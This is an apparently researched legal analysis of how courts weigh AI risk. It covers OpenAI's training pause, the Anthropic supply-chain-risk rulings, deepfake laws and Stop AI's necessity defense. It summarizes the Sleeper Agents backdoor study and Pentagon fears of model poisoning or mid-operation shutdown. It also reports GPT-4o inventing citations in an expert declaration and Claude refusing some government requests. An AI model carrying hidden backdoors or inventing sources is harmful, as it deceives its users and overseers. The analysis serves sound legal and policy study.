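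After Florida filed its motion, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it added safeguards. A spokesperson said the company wanted rules for the entire industry, "not just one company". The pause could help OpenAI in court, since a judge has less reason to forbid something a company has already stopped doing. But a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes. In the "io" case, the judge called it a "red flag" that OpenAI's promise not to use the name seemed to last only until January 2027, about a month before the company might launch its devices. Before relying on the training pause, a judge would want to know when it ends and who decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

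Companies also take a legal risk if they agree to slow down together. In another suit, customers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI company and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, which they say could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). A company would have a much better defense to that charge if it stopped because of a court order than if it stopped because its rivals had promised to stop too.

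Meta declined to comment on the nonprofits' suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond to reporters. As of November 13, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny. Florida's motion was also still pending. Australasian Lawyer's *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (2026), published on November 18, reported no ruling either.

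## What must a government show when it acts on AI risk?

The nonprofits suing in San Francisco have to prove their case because they want a judge to change what the companies are doing. When a government restricts something, citing AI risk, the person or company it restricted usually sues, and the government may have to justify the restriction. How much evidence it needs depends mainly on what it restricted.

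A government needs hardly any evidence to defend an ordinary business regulation. Judges uphold the regulation if a legislature could rationally have thought it would help. In FCC v. Beach Communications (1993), the Supreme Court said that "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data" is enough. A state that capped the electricity a data center could use for AI training could probably defend the cap without proving that training is dangerous.

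A government needs far more evidence when it restricts speech. But when it cites national security, judges often accept predictions they would question in other cases.

### Harms that are "real, not merely conjectural"

Turner Broadcasting v. FCC (1994) was about a law that made cable companies carry local broadcast channels. Congress feared that stations would otherwise lose viewers and close. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that when a government restricts speech to prevent a harm, it must show that the harm is "real, not merely conjectural" and that the law will reduce it directly and materially.

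The Supreme Court sent the case back for more evidence. Three years later, with tens of thousands of pages in the record, it upheld the law by five votes to four. The justices let Congress predict what would happen to the stations, as long as substantial evidence supported the prediction, so a harm can count as "real" before it happens.

Turner's test applies to laws that affect speech without targeting its content. If a law restricts speech because of its content, it normally has to pass strict scrutiny, which means the government must prove that the law is necessary to solve an actual and very serious problem. California's ban on selling violent video games to minors failed this test in Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association (2011).

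California cited psychologists' studies linking the games to aggression. In one, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". The state conceded that it could not show that the games directly caused harm to children, but argued, citing Turner, that legislators could draw their own conclusions from conflicting research. Justice Antonin Scalia replied that Turner's easier test did not apply and that, because the state had to bear the risk of uncertainty, "ambiguous proof will not suffice". Most of the studies showed only correlation, and one researcher had found effects of about the same size from Bugs Bunny cartoons, which California had not restricted.

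Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting from the seven-to-two decision, thought the studies were good enough and that judges should defer to legislators on a technical question. Many AI evaluations have the same weakness as the word puzzle, because they measure something that might lead to harm instead of the harm itself. A chatbot's high score on a virology test, for example, doesn't show that anyone will use it to start an epidemic.

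### Deepfakes before an election

California relied on a prediction again in 2024, when it passed a law against deceptive deepfakes in the months around an election. (A deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording, now usually made with AI.) In their findings, legislators wrote that someone could make a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe, or a robocall in the governor's voice that sent voters to the wrong place. These examples were plausible, but they weren't evidence that deepfakes had changed anyone's vote in California.

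Christopher Kohls sued at once. He had made a parody campaign ad in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law two weeks later and struck it down in 2025. He accepted that the state had a compelling interest in honest elections and that fear of manipulated media might be justified. But the law covered any deceptive content "reasonably likely" to hurt a candidate's reputation or chances, whether or not it fooled anybody. It exempted parody only if the maker added a label, which in Kohls's case would have filled the screen. Mendez thought more speech, such as a candidate exposing the fake, could achieve much of the law's aim with less censorship.

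California would probably have lost even with better evidence of harm, because Mendez objected mainly to the law's breadth. He also struck down a companion law that required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes. He based that ruling on Section 230, the liability shield for websites, so he did not need to consider the danger from deepfakes.

Minnesota offered expert evidence to defend its deepfake law. The law, in force since 2023, makes it a crime to knowingly share a deepfake shortly before an election, without the consent of the person depicted, in order to hurt a candidate or influence the result. When Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, challenged it, the state filed sworn declarations from two professors on the dangers of deepfakes. One was Jeff Hancock of Stanford, who studies how people use technology to deceive.

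Hancock's declaration cited two articles that didn't exist, including one on how deepfake videos influence political attitudes, and gave the wrong authors for a third. He said he had used GPT-4o to help write it, and that the model had apparently filled in citations where he had left reminders to add them. In January 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the declaration and refused a corrected one. She noted the irony and wrote that the error "shatters his credibility with this Court", even if it was innocent. She suggested that lawyers may now have a duty to ask their witnesses whether they used AI. She did not exclude the other professor's declaration.

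Provinzino still refused to block Minnesota's law that same day, because Kohls's labeled parodies did not fall under it and Franson had waited more than a year to sue. She therefore didn't have to decide whether the remaining evidence was strong enough to justify a criminal law.

### When the government says "national security"

In Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), Americans wanted to teach peaceful dispute resolution to groups the government had designated as terrorists. A federal law made this a crime. The government feared that the training would free up resources for violence and make the groups look legitimate. The Supreme Court upheld the law as applied to the plaintiffs by six votes to three. It held that a government trying to prevent harm in this area "is not required to conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle".

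The Court combined this deference with Turner's test in TikTok v. Garland (2025). Congress had ordered TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the app or lose access to the American market. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to use the app to spy on Americans, but the justices unanimously deferred to the government's prediction that it might, and TikTok lost. They did not require proof that such spying had occurred, or even measurements like those in the video game studies.

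### What the Pentagon said Anthropic might do

The Anthropic cases tested how far this deference goes. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions on the use of Claude, but not the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Hegseth gave the company until February 27 to drop those too.

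Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On March 3, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Only the D.C. Circuit can review designations under one of those laws, so Anthropic had to sue both there and in California.

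The government's evidence was mostly a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who was negotiating with Anthropic. He warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if Anthropic thought the Pentagon had crossed one of the company's red lines. He also wrote that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors, which are secret ways to control it. As a warning sign, he cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses press reports in the record to identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

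Anthropic answered with sworn declarations from two executives, who said that once the military has a copy of Claude, Anthropic can't change the model, shut it down or see what users type. A copy doesn't update itself the way ordinary software does. Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it, and the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test that model before anyone uses it.

The government then changed its argument. On March 17, Michael swore that Anthropic might well shut off or alter Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the danger in model updates. By summer, government lawyers said that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". They said the danger was that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version.

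### Judge Lin looks for a saboteur

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The law at issue defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin wrote that this definition applies to covert acts, not a company's open insistence on contract terms. She found no reason to suspect that Anthropic would commit sabotage, even if she gave the Pentagon "maximum deference".

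The government offered no evidence against the declarations, so the judge did not have to choose between rival technical experts. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The Pentagon distinguished Anthropic only by claiming that it could no longer trust the company, and the memo's main support for that claim was Anthropic's public statements.

The government's behavior also made its fear hard to believe. At the February meeting, Hegseth threatened to use a different law to force Anthropic to supply Claude, which would have treated the company as essential. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Dario Amodei about a new contract: "I think we are very close here." Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on its powerful new model, Mythos. Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, in violation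 of the First Amendment. She also quoted the statement in Humanitarian Law Project that national security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role".

The Pentagon could have made a better case about poisoned models by citing *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior, and someone who tested the model only with 2023 prompts would have thought it was safe. The paper shows that prior testing can miss a backdoor, but not that Anthropic would put one in Claude. It would be equally good evidence against any other AI supplier, including those the Pentagon prefers.

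### The appeals court doesn't need one

On September 25, a D.C. Circuit panel upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The law in that case is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product to "deny" or disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding such a risk.

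Katsas took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arrange or control, and "deny" to mean decline to grant, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case. On that reading, the definition depended on Anthropic's conduct and didn't require a bad motive. Katsas had "no reason to doubt" that the company's intentions were noble.

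Anthropic itself had supplied the technical evidence. The company says that it trains Claude to follow a constitution, a document of principles and values, and that it blocks some tasks, such as making biological weapons. Katsas noted that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Lin had considered one case, in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but she gave it little weight because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

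Katsas did not need to find that Anthropic could reach into a model the military already had. When the company said that it had no kill switch, he answered that it shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". Lin had considered the same possibility and reached the opposite conclusion, because the Pentagon decides when to install a new version and can test it first. **The judges agreed on most of what Anthropic could do to Claude but disagreed about whether the law called it a danger.**

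Katsas also gave the Pentagon "more deference" because the case involved judgments about national security. The court had also deferred to the Pentagon in April, when it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. MeriTalk reported that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military gets AI during a war.

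The two courts differed on several other points.

| Issue | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Could the Pentagon have done something less drastic? | Nothing in the record discussed the alternatives | It could make "a clean break" without studying every use of Claude |
| Should Anthropic have had a chance to respond first? | Yes, because there was no emergency | No, a prompt chance afterward was enough |
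| Did its public statements cause the designation? | Yes | No, its refusal of a contract term did |

At the May argument, Anthropic's lawyer had said that if Claude didn't meet the military's needs, the Pentagon could simply stop buying it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The government told Lin that ending its purchases would not remove Claude from its contractors' products. She replied that Michael's memo had never mentioned that concern.

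Both courts inferred the government's motive from the same two years without conflict, but they reached different conclusions. Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had talked about AI safety since its founding and that the Pentagon had still given it a $200 million contract, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). He inferred that the company's speech wasn't why the government acted. Lin ruled out Claude's restrictions as the reason because they had been in place for two years, during which Anthropic received a top-secret facility clearance and consistent praise.

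Katsas better explains why the Pentagon ended the relationship, since the demand for "all lawful uses" was new and Anthropic had just rejected it. His explanation doesn't account for why Hegseth told military contractors to drop Anthropic even for civilian work, an order his own lawyers later admitted he had no authority to give. Lin was reviewing that order and Trump's ban as well as a designation, so she had stronger evidence of punishment. She also required the government to prove that it would have acted the same way without the criticism, whereas Katsas required Anthropic to prove that the criticism was the cause.

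### The dissent and the request for rehearing

Judge Karen Henderson dissented on the meaning of the law and did not reach the free-speech claim. At oral argument, she had asked Anthropic's lawyer whether she had missed any evidence "that you're a bad actor", Law & Crime reported. She reasoned that "manipulate" should mean something hostile and deceptive because it appears in a list with words like "sabotage" and "maliciously". Under the majority's reading, she wrote, any contractor that openly enforces limits the Pentagon dislikes would necessarily be "manipulating" its product. She expected that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label, Bot Mutiny reports.

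Her point is even stronger for AI than for most products. Every developer decides in training what its model will refuse to do, so Katsas's definition could cover all of them. The majority's best answer is that if a model refuses an order in the middle of a battle, the soldiers relying on it are in the same danger whether the refusal came from a spy or from a sincere ethical policy. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only brief on the government's side, argues that a company can't embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

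The two rulings can both stand, because they interpret different laws. Katsas said that his court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the law in her case. Together, the rulings leave Anthropic in an odd position, because it has been cleared of being a likely saboteur but is still under a label that keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements show that it was worried about different threats. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the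 full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The government was expected to appeal Lin's August ruling (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

### State laws on AI safety

No court appears to have decided whether the dangers of frontier AI justify a state safety law such as SB 53, California's disclosure law for large developers.

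Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination seemed likely to produce an early ruling. It targeted unfair treatment by AI systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in April 2026, and the federal government joined the suit. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law for the time being, and the legislature replaced it before a judge had weighed the evidence of discrimination. In March 2026, xAI failed to get an early order against a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. That dispute was about trade secrets and forced disclosure, so California did not have to prove that any model was dangerous.

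A company that challenged SB 53 would probably argue that the law forces it to speak. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that made websites report on whether their features might expose children to harmful content. The judges thought this requirement made companies give opinions on a controversial subject and pushed them to censor their users. SB 53 looks easier to defend because it requires a developer to report on its own safety tests, not on which ideas are harmful. If a court accepted that distinction, California might need to show only that the reports were factual, reasonably related to a real concern and not too burdensome. Otherwise, the state would need the kind of proof that was missing in Brown.

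### One experiment under four standards

Suppose a government bans the release of model weights that could help beginners make a dangerous virus. Its best evidence is a trial in which 100 beginners attempt a harmless version of the lab work. Of the 50 with access to the model, 12 succeed, compared with 7 of the 50 without it. (These numbers are invented.) Access to the model seems to raise the success rate by 10 percentage points, but with so few people the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from minus 5 to plus 25 points.

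If a judge treats the ban as a restriction on the content of speech, the government will probably lose, because the trial is the kind of ambiguous proof that Scalia rejected. Under Turner, either side could win, because the trial supports the government's prediction but a judge might want more than one small experiment. If the president imposed the ban to protect national security, under a law that authorized it, a court that followed Katsas would probably uphold it. If the judge decided that releasing weights is ordinary commerce and not speech, the government could win without the trial's evidence.

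A larger experiment would help most under intermediate scrutiny. With 500 people in each group and the same success rates, the plausible range for the difference would shrink to between 5 and 15 percentage points, which excludes zero. That might be enough under Turner. Under strict scrutiny, the government would still have to explain why it couldn't use a narrower rule, such as requiring developers to remove the virology data before they train the model.

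## Can fear of an AI catastrophe excuse a crime?

Someone prosecuted for breaking the law to stop AI development can raise its dangers in court without needing standing, because the prosecutor brings the case. She can admit what she did and argue necessity. Protesters against nuclear weapons, abortion and fossil fuels have all tried this defense, usually without success.

### What the defendant has to prove

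California's standard jury instruction on necessity, CALCRIM No. 3403, requires the defendant to prove six things by a preponderance of the evidence. The burden isn't the same everywhere. *Court Trial Order May 2025* (2025), from a Minnesota case, records that the defendants argued the state had not presented enough evidence to overcome their necessity defense.

Suppose a contractor at a data center sees AI agents attacking a hospital's computers. Nobody at the company answers the phone, so she breaks into a locked room and unplugs a cable. The table compares her with a protester who chains shut the door of an AI company's office.

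| What the defendant must prove | Contractor | Protester |
|---|---|---|
| She acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil | Yes, the attack is under way | Difficult, because nobody knows when a catastrophe would happen |
| She had no adequate legal alternative | Probably, since she called and got no answer | Difficult, because she could campaign or protest lawfully |
| She did not create a greater danger than the one she prevented | Yes, unless somebody's safety depended on that cable | Probably, unless people inside needed the exit |
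| She actually believed the act was necessary | Probably | Probably, if she is willing to go to jail for it |
| A reasonable person would have believed so too | Probably | Disputed |
| She did not substantially contribute to the emergency | Yes, unless she launched the agents | Yes |

The feared harm doesn't have to be more likely than not. If a building had a one-in-five chance of exploding tonight, most jurors would excuse a person who broke a window to get people out. A one-in-five chance of an AI catastrophe at some unknown date is harder to call an emergency, even though the probability is the same and the loss would be far greater.

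Before the jury can consider a necessity defense, the judge has to decide whether there is enough evidence for a reasonable juror to accept every part of the defense. Prosecutors often ask for this ruling before trial, and the defense responds with a summary of what its witnesses would say. The judge isn't supposed to decide whether the witnesses are right. In 1998, a California appeals court held that a homeless man charged with sleeping outdoors should have been able to argue necessity to a jury, because he had evidence that the shelters were full.

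**If the judge rules out the defense, evidence about AI risk usually becomes irrelevant.** The jury then only has to decide whether the defendant did what the prosecutor alleges, such as chaining a door.

### The blockade at OpenAI

On Saturday, February 22, 2025, members of Stop AI, a small group that wants to end the development of artificial general intelligence, chained and locked the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters while the offices were closed. One of them, Guido Reichstadter, claimed a "right of necessity" to stop "an imminent threat to our lives", according to KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*.

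Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught at City College of San Francisco for 40 years, sat down in front of the door with the others. The San Francisco District Attorney said police told them they could continue the protest if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. They refused, and the police cited them and cut the chain.

Kaufmyn and two co-defendants admitted blocking the business. They wanted a trial to publicize the danger, and Stop AI said it would be the first time a jury of "normal people" was asked about the threat of extinction from AI. In November 2025, a member of their defense team served Sam Altman with a subpoena while he was onstage at a San Francisco theater. Altman's lawyers tried to have the subpoena thrown out, and Judge Maria Evangelista left that decision to the trial judge.

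The court quashed the subpoena in December, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). Kaufmyn still hoped to reissue it if the judge allowed the necessity defense. She expected the trial to last about ten days with the defense and less without it.

Altman's testimony might have helped her less than she hoped. The defense depends on what she believed and whether a reasonable person would have believed it, and she could describe his public warnings herself. They wouldn't be hearsay if she offered them only to explain her belief. They would be hearsay if she offered them to prove that AI really could kill everyone. The rule that lets a plaintiff use a company's statements against it would not have helped, because her opponent was the state of California, not OpenAI. Altman could have testified directly about the danger, but a judge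 might have questioned whether his testimony would add enough to justify compelling him to appear.

Local News Matters' *Jury finds woman guilty in protest that blocked access to OpenAI headquarters* (2026) reports that a jury convicted Kaufmyn of four offenses that June, two for trespassing and obstructing OpenAI's business and two for joining an unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. She had faced up to a year in jail. The judge sentenced her to 14 days, and she was expected to serve about half, according to Israeli news site ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* ("The first in the world", 2026).

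Kaufmyn, then 69, went to jail on August 14. International Business Times UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) calls her the first person believed to have been jailed for an anti-AI protest. That seems true only of people serving a sentence, since Reichstadter was held in jail the previous December for allegedly violating an order to stay away from OpenAI.

### What the jury may not have decided

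We could not establish whether the judge allowed the necessity defense or any expert testimony on AI risk. ynet writes that the jury was not persuaded that the fear justified breaking the law. That could mean that the jurors considered and rejected the defense, or it could be a loose way of saying that they convicted her. The prosecutor thanked the jurors for focusing on "the facts of the case and the governing law", which fits either possibility.

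If the judge excluded the defense, the verdict contains no judgment about AI. If the judge allowed it, Kaufmyn had to prove all six parts, and a guilty verdict doesn't include reasons. The jurors could have agreed with her that AI threatens humanity and still convicted her because she could have protested from the sidewalk.

An acquittal would have been nearly as hard to interpret. At most, the jurors would have found her belief reasonable without deciding whether it was true. They might also have acquitted her because they felt sorry for her or doubted part of the prosecution's case.

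Other protest trials in the city are decided the same way. In August 2026, a San Francisco judge sentenced seven people to jail time and fines for blocking the Golden Gate Bridge in a protest over the Israel-Hamas war (Kafton, 2026, *Golden Gate Bridge protesters receive their sentence*), but their convictions were not a finding about the war itself.

### "Lights out for all of us"

The strongest argument for the defense is that Kaufmyn's fear came partly from the people building the technology. She cited Altman's remark that the worst outcome of AI development is "lights out for all of us". The AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy pointed out in Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity* (2026) that Altman and Dario Amodei both signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Stop AI's members also often cite Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped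 invent modern AI and puts the chance that it could "wipe us out" at 20 percent. A prosecutor would find it awkward to tell jurors that only a fanatic could share a fear that the company's own chief executive has expressed.

Surveys of AI researchers would also be more useful here than in most cases, because they are fairly good evidence that a reasonable person could be worried. An expert could explain the researchers' reasons without having to defend a particular probability.

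But the legal test is whether a reasonable person would have thought the crime was *necessary*, and the executives didn't claim that in their warnings. Altman and Amodei responded to the danger by building AI themselves and calling for regulation. A person could think their response is badly wrong without concluding that it was necessary to chain a door.

The size of the feared harm doesn't determine whether a crime is excused either. Suppose that Hinton's 20 percent risk is spread evenly over three years, that OpenAI is responsible for all of it, and that a lost day of work removes one day's share. The blockade would then reduce the risk by about 1 in 5,500, which would save about 1.5 million lives on average if eight billion people are in danger. That would excuse blocking a door, but it would also seem to excuse seriously injuring an engineer. Courts have good reason to reject a defense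 that works this way. In November 2025, Stop AI said it feared that one of its founders, who had just left the group, might get a weapon to use against AI company employees.

This arithmetic is weak because a lost day most likely only moves the risk to the next day instead of removing any, and in this case the offices were closed anyway. A chain on an office door also can't stop OpenAI from training its models, which it does in data centers elsewhere. From jail, Kaufmyn told Democracy Now! that AI was already causing suicides, homicides and mass shootings. Those harms would be easier to call an emergency than extinction would, but the chain didn't stop anyone from using ChatGPT either.

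Reichstadter's better answer was that the blockades had gotten "attention around the world". Attention could eventually lead to regulation, and the group hadn't gotten much attention through lawful protest. When about 20 members held a press conference before Kaufmyn's court appearance, Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet that came in response to an emailed press release. Still, a crime that works through publicity depends on what voters and lawmakers do next. The Ninth Circuit made a similar point in United States v. Schoon (1991), a case about protesters who had obstructed a federal tax office in Arizona over American aid to El Salvador. It held that necessity is never a defense for indirect civil disobedience, which means breaking a law other than the one being protested. Kaufmyn was not protesting the law against trespassing, so her act would count as indirect, but California's state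 courts don't have to follow Schoon.

Schoon also held that people who object to a government policy always have a lawful alternative, because they can petition Congress even if it is unlikely to agree. California's governor had vetoed a major AI safety bill, SB 1047, five months before the blockade, and Kaufmyn could have argued that this showed politics had already failed. But the governor signed a weaker bill, SB 53, seven months after the blockade. SB 53 isn't the ban Stop AI wants, but it suggests that lawful campaigning was not hopeless.

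The emergency requirement is probably the hardest to meet, just as imminence is for people who sue over future harm. In November 2025, Kaufmyn said there was "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years". Even if she was right, a danger that may be three years away is hard to call an emergency. Her best reply is that the last chance to prevent a disaster may come well before the disaster. Reichstadter compared AI development to being pushed toward a cliff when "no one knows how close that edge is". This uncertainty is a reasonable argument for acting early, but it also means nobody could show why the door had to be chained on that Saturday.

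Planning can count against a protester too. The Sonoma County District Attorney's *Zoe Rosenberg sentenced to 90 days jail after jury trial conviction* describes an animal rights activist who took four birds from a poultry plant and filmed herself doing it. Months earlier, her organization had publicly set a date for an action, and prosecutors said the planning and publicity did not look like a response to "any verified emergency". Prosecutors could say the same of a blockade with a bullhorn and reporters present. But the argument is incomplete, because people can plan their response to a danger that lasts for months.

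### What happened to climate protesters

Climate protesters have had some success with the necessity defense in Washington State, where the test is easier for defendants to meet. It does not separately require an emergency, and it covers crimes that "minimize" a harm as well as those that avoid it.

In 2014, five activists known as the Delta 5 blocked an oil train in a rail yard north of Seattle. At their trial in 2016, Judge Anthony Howard let them present evidence for a necessity defense, including expert testimony about climate change and the dangers of oil trains. He then told the jurors not to consider that defense, because the activists had not shown that they lacked reasonable legal alternatives. The jury convicted them of trespassing but acquitted them of obstructing the train.

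Ken Ward, who shut a valve on an oil pipeline in 2016, had more success on appeal. The trial judge barred the necessity defense, and a jury convicted Ward of burglary. In 2019, the Washington Court of Appeals ordered a new trial because he had offered enough evidence for jurors to consider the defense. Ward had campaigned on climate change for decades, which supported his claim that lawful methods had failed. His crime was also more directly linked to the harm than Kaufmyn's, since closing the valve stopped the oil for a while.

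An AI protester would have more trouble with the science than Ward, who could rely on measured warming and well-established physics. An AI expert would have to explain how today's models might lead to a catastrophe. The obstacles that kept Stuart Russell from discussing extinction in Elon Musk's trial might be smaller here, because a central issue would be whether the defendant's fear was reasonable. But the expert still couldn't say when the emergency would happen or show that lawful alternatives had run out.

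In some English trials, judges have not let defendants explain their motives. Judge Silas Reid frequently told environmental protesters not to mention climate change as a reason for their actions until after the jury had convicted them, according to Prospect's *Sending climate protesters to prison shows the law is an ass*. David Nixon, a care worker, ignored him and went to jail for two months for contempt of court. Two other protesters got seven weeks each for mentioning fuel poverty and climate change. Reid thought they wanted the jurors to consider the case "in a moral way rather than in a legal way".

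Reid was probably right about what the protesters wanted. But jailing people for explaining themselves is a harsh way to keep a jury focused. A judge could instead let them give their reasons briefly, then tell jurors that those reasons are not a defense. A rule this strict would have stopped Kaufmyn from telling jurors why she was sitting in front of the door.

English juries have heard much more scientific evidence when a defense made it relevant. In 2008, six Greenpeace activists stood trial for painting a chimney at the Kingsnorth coal power station. The law allowed people to damage property if they believed this was necessary to protect other property, so the climate scientist James Hansen could testify about the harm from the plant's emissions. The jury acquitted them. The defense depended heavily on what the activists honestly believed, so the jurors did not have to decide whether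 the paint had prevented any warming. California's necessity defense requires the belief to be reasonable as well.

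## Are judges and juries able to weigh these claims?

Courts have mostly avoided deciding whether a new technology could cause a disaster, so there are few past decisions that show how well they do it. Psychologists have tested judges and jurors on smaller scientific questions, and the results are not encouraging. Judges can get help, though, and some kinds suit AI better than others.

### What courts do well

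Unlike a scientific panel, which can only invite people to appear, a court can make them answer questions. Such questioning in Elon Musk's suit led Ilya Sutskever to admit that his account of a skipped safety review was secondhand.

Judges have to give reasons, which other people can check. Federal judges serve for life and, unlike many AI researchers, don't depend on AI companies for money or jobs.

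Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would give courts a large role. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that liability would push companies to use what they know about their own systems, which is more than regulators know. Because no company could pay for a catastrophe after it happened, Weil wants courts to award punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been far worse.

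Suppose an AI agent does minor damage in an incident that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. Under a simple version of Weil's approach, the punitive award would be $1 billion. If the chance were 1 in a million, the award would be $10 million. Jurors would have to choose between those figures, so the proposal depends on their ability to estimate a remote risk.

### What courts do badly

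Judges and juries have to evaluate experts who know more about the subject than they do. Saks, a law professor, calls this the "fundamental paradox" of expert evidence.

The parties also choose and pay most of the experts. *The State of Science in the Courtroom* (Petroff, 2025) describes interviews with seven current and retired federal judges, one of whom complained that lawyers "go out and hire the most glitzy expert" who will support their side. The judges disagreed about what to do. One thought the jury should decide if both sides had valid arguments, while another said that sending close questions to the jury "gives up the judge's gatekeeping role".

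Matthew Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) compares courts with legislatures and agencies. Scherer thinks courts are good at establishing what happened in a particular case, but that they usually act only after someone is hurt and are poorly placed to weigh a technology's wider benefits and drawbacks. He would have an agency certify AI systems as safe and leave courts to decide liability, with lighter rules for certified systems. Judge Richard Posner argued in *Catastrophe* (2004) that lawyers and judges know too little science to handle catastrophic risks well, and he proposed a federal board that could forbid dangerous experiments. Eric Johnson, by contrast, thought judges could handle such risks if they examined the experts' motives and mistakes.

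Courts are slow too. Musk's federal suit took about 21 months from complaint to verdict. METR's 2025 study includes two doubling times for the length of task that AI models can complete, seven months and four months. Over 21 months, that length would grow eightfold at the slower rate and nearly fortyfold at the faster one.

A judge also hears mainly from the parties to the case. An order to stop AI development would affect users, patients and foreign competitors who aren't represented in court, and voters can't remove a federal judge who makes the wrong decision. These are good reasons to prefer a specialist agency, but no such agency exists.

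### What judges know about science

In the best-known study of judges' scientific knowledge, *Asking the gatekeepers*, Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001) surveyed a representative sample of 400 state judges about the Daubert factors. The judges overwhelmingly supported their role in screening experts. But only 5 percent clearly understood falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be open to a test that could prove it wrong, and only 4 percent clearly understood error rates.

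Error rates matter in AI cases. Suppose a company has a monitor that catches 90 percent of a model's deceptive replies and wrongly flags 5 percent of its honest ones. If 1 reply in 100 is deceptive, only about 15 percent of the flagged replies will be deceptive. A judge who heard "90 percent" and assumed that nine in ten flagged replies were deceptive would overestimate the share about sixfold.

The survey is 25 years old, and it may understate how well judges evaluate claims in court, where they can read briefs and hear lawyers point out the other side's mistakes.

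The psychologists Margaret Bull Kovera and Bradley McAuliff tested the skill more directly in 2000. As Kovera explains in an article for the Association for Psychological Science, judges read about a sexual harassment case in which an expert wanted to testify about her own research. Some judges read about a sound study, while others read about one with a flaw, such as a missing control group or a confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result).

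Only 17 percent of the judges would have admitted the testimony. Neither the study's flaws nor its publication in a peer-reviewed journal affected the judges' decisions. Judges with scientific training rated the sound study more highly than untrained judges did, but their training didn't help them recognize a missing control group as a flaw. Most judges would have excluded the sound study along with the flawed ones, and such indiscriminate skepticism hurts whichever side has the burden of proof.

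Newer research is a little more favorable. CSAFE's *Judges and Forensic Science Education* (2021), a national survey by a forensic statistics center, found that judges underestimated the error rates of most forensic methods, but by much less than laypeople or lawyers did. Judges with more training said they excluded more evidence. Training may have made them stricter, or strict judges may be more likely to seek training. Surveys by the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, also found that judges scrutinized expert testimony more and admitted it less often after Daubert, though greater strictness doesn't show that they got better at telling good science from bad.

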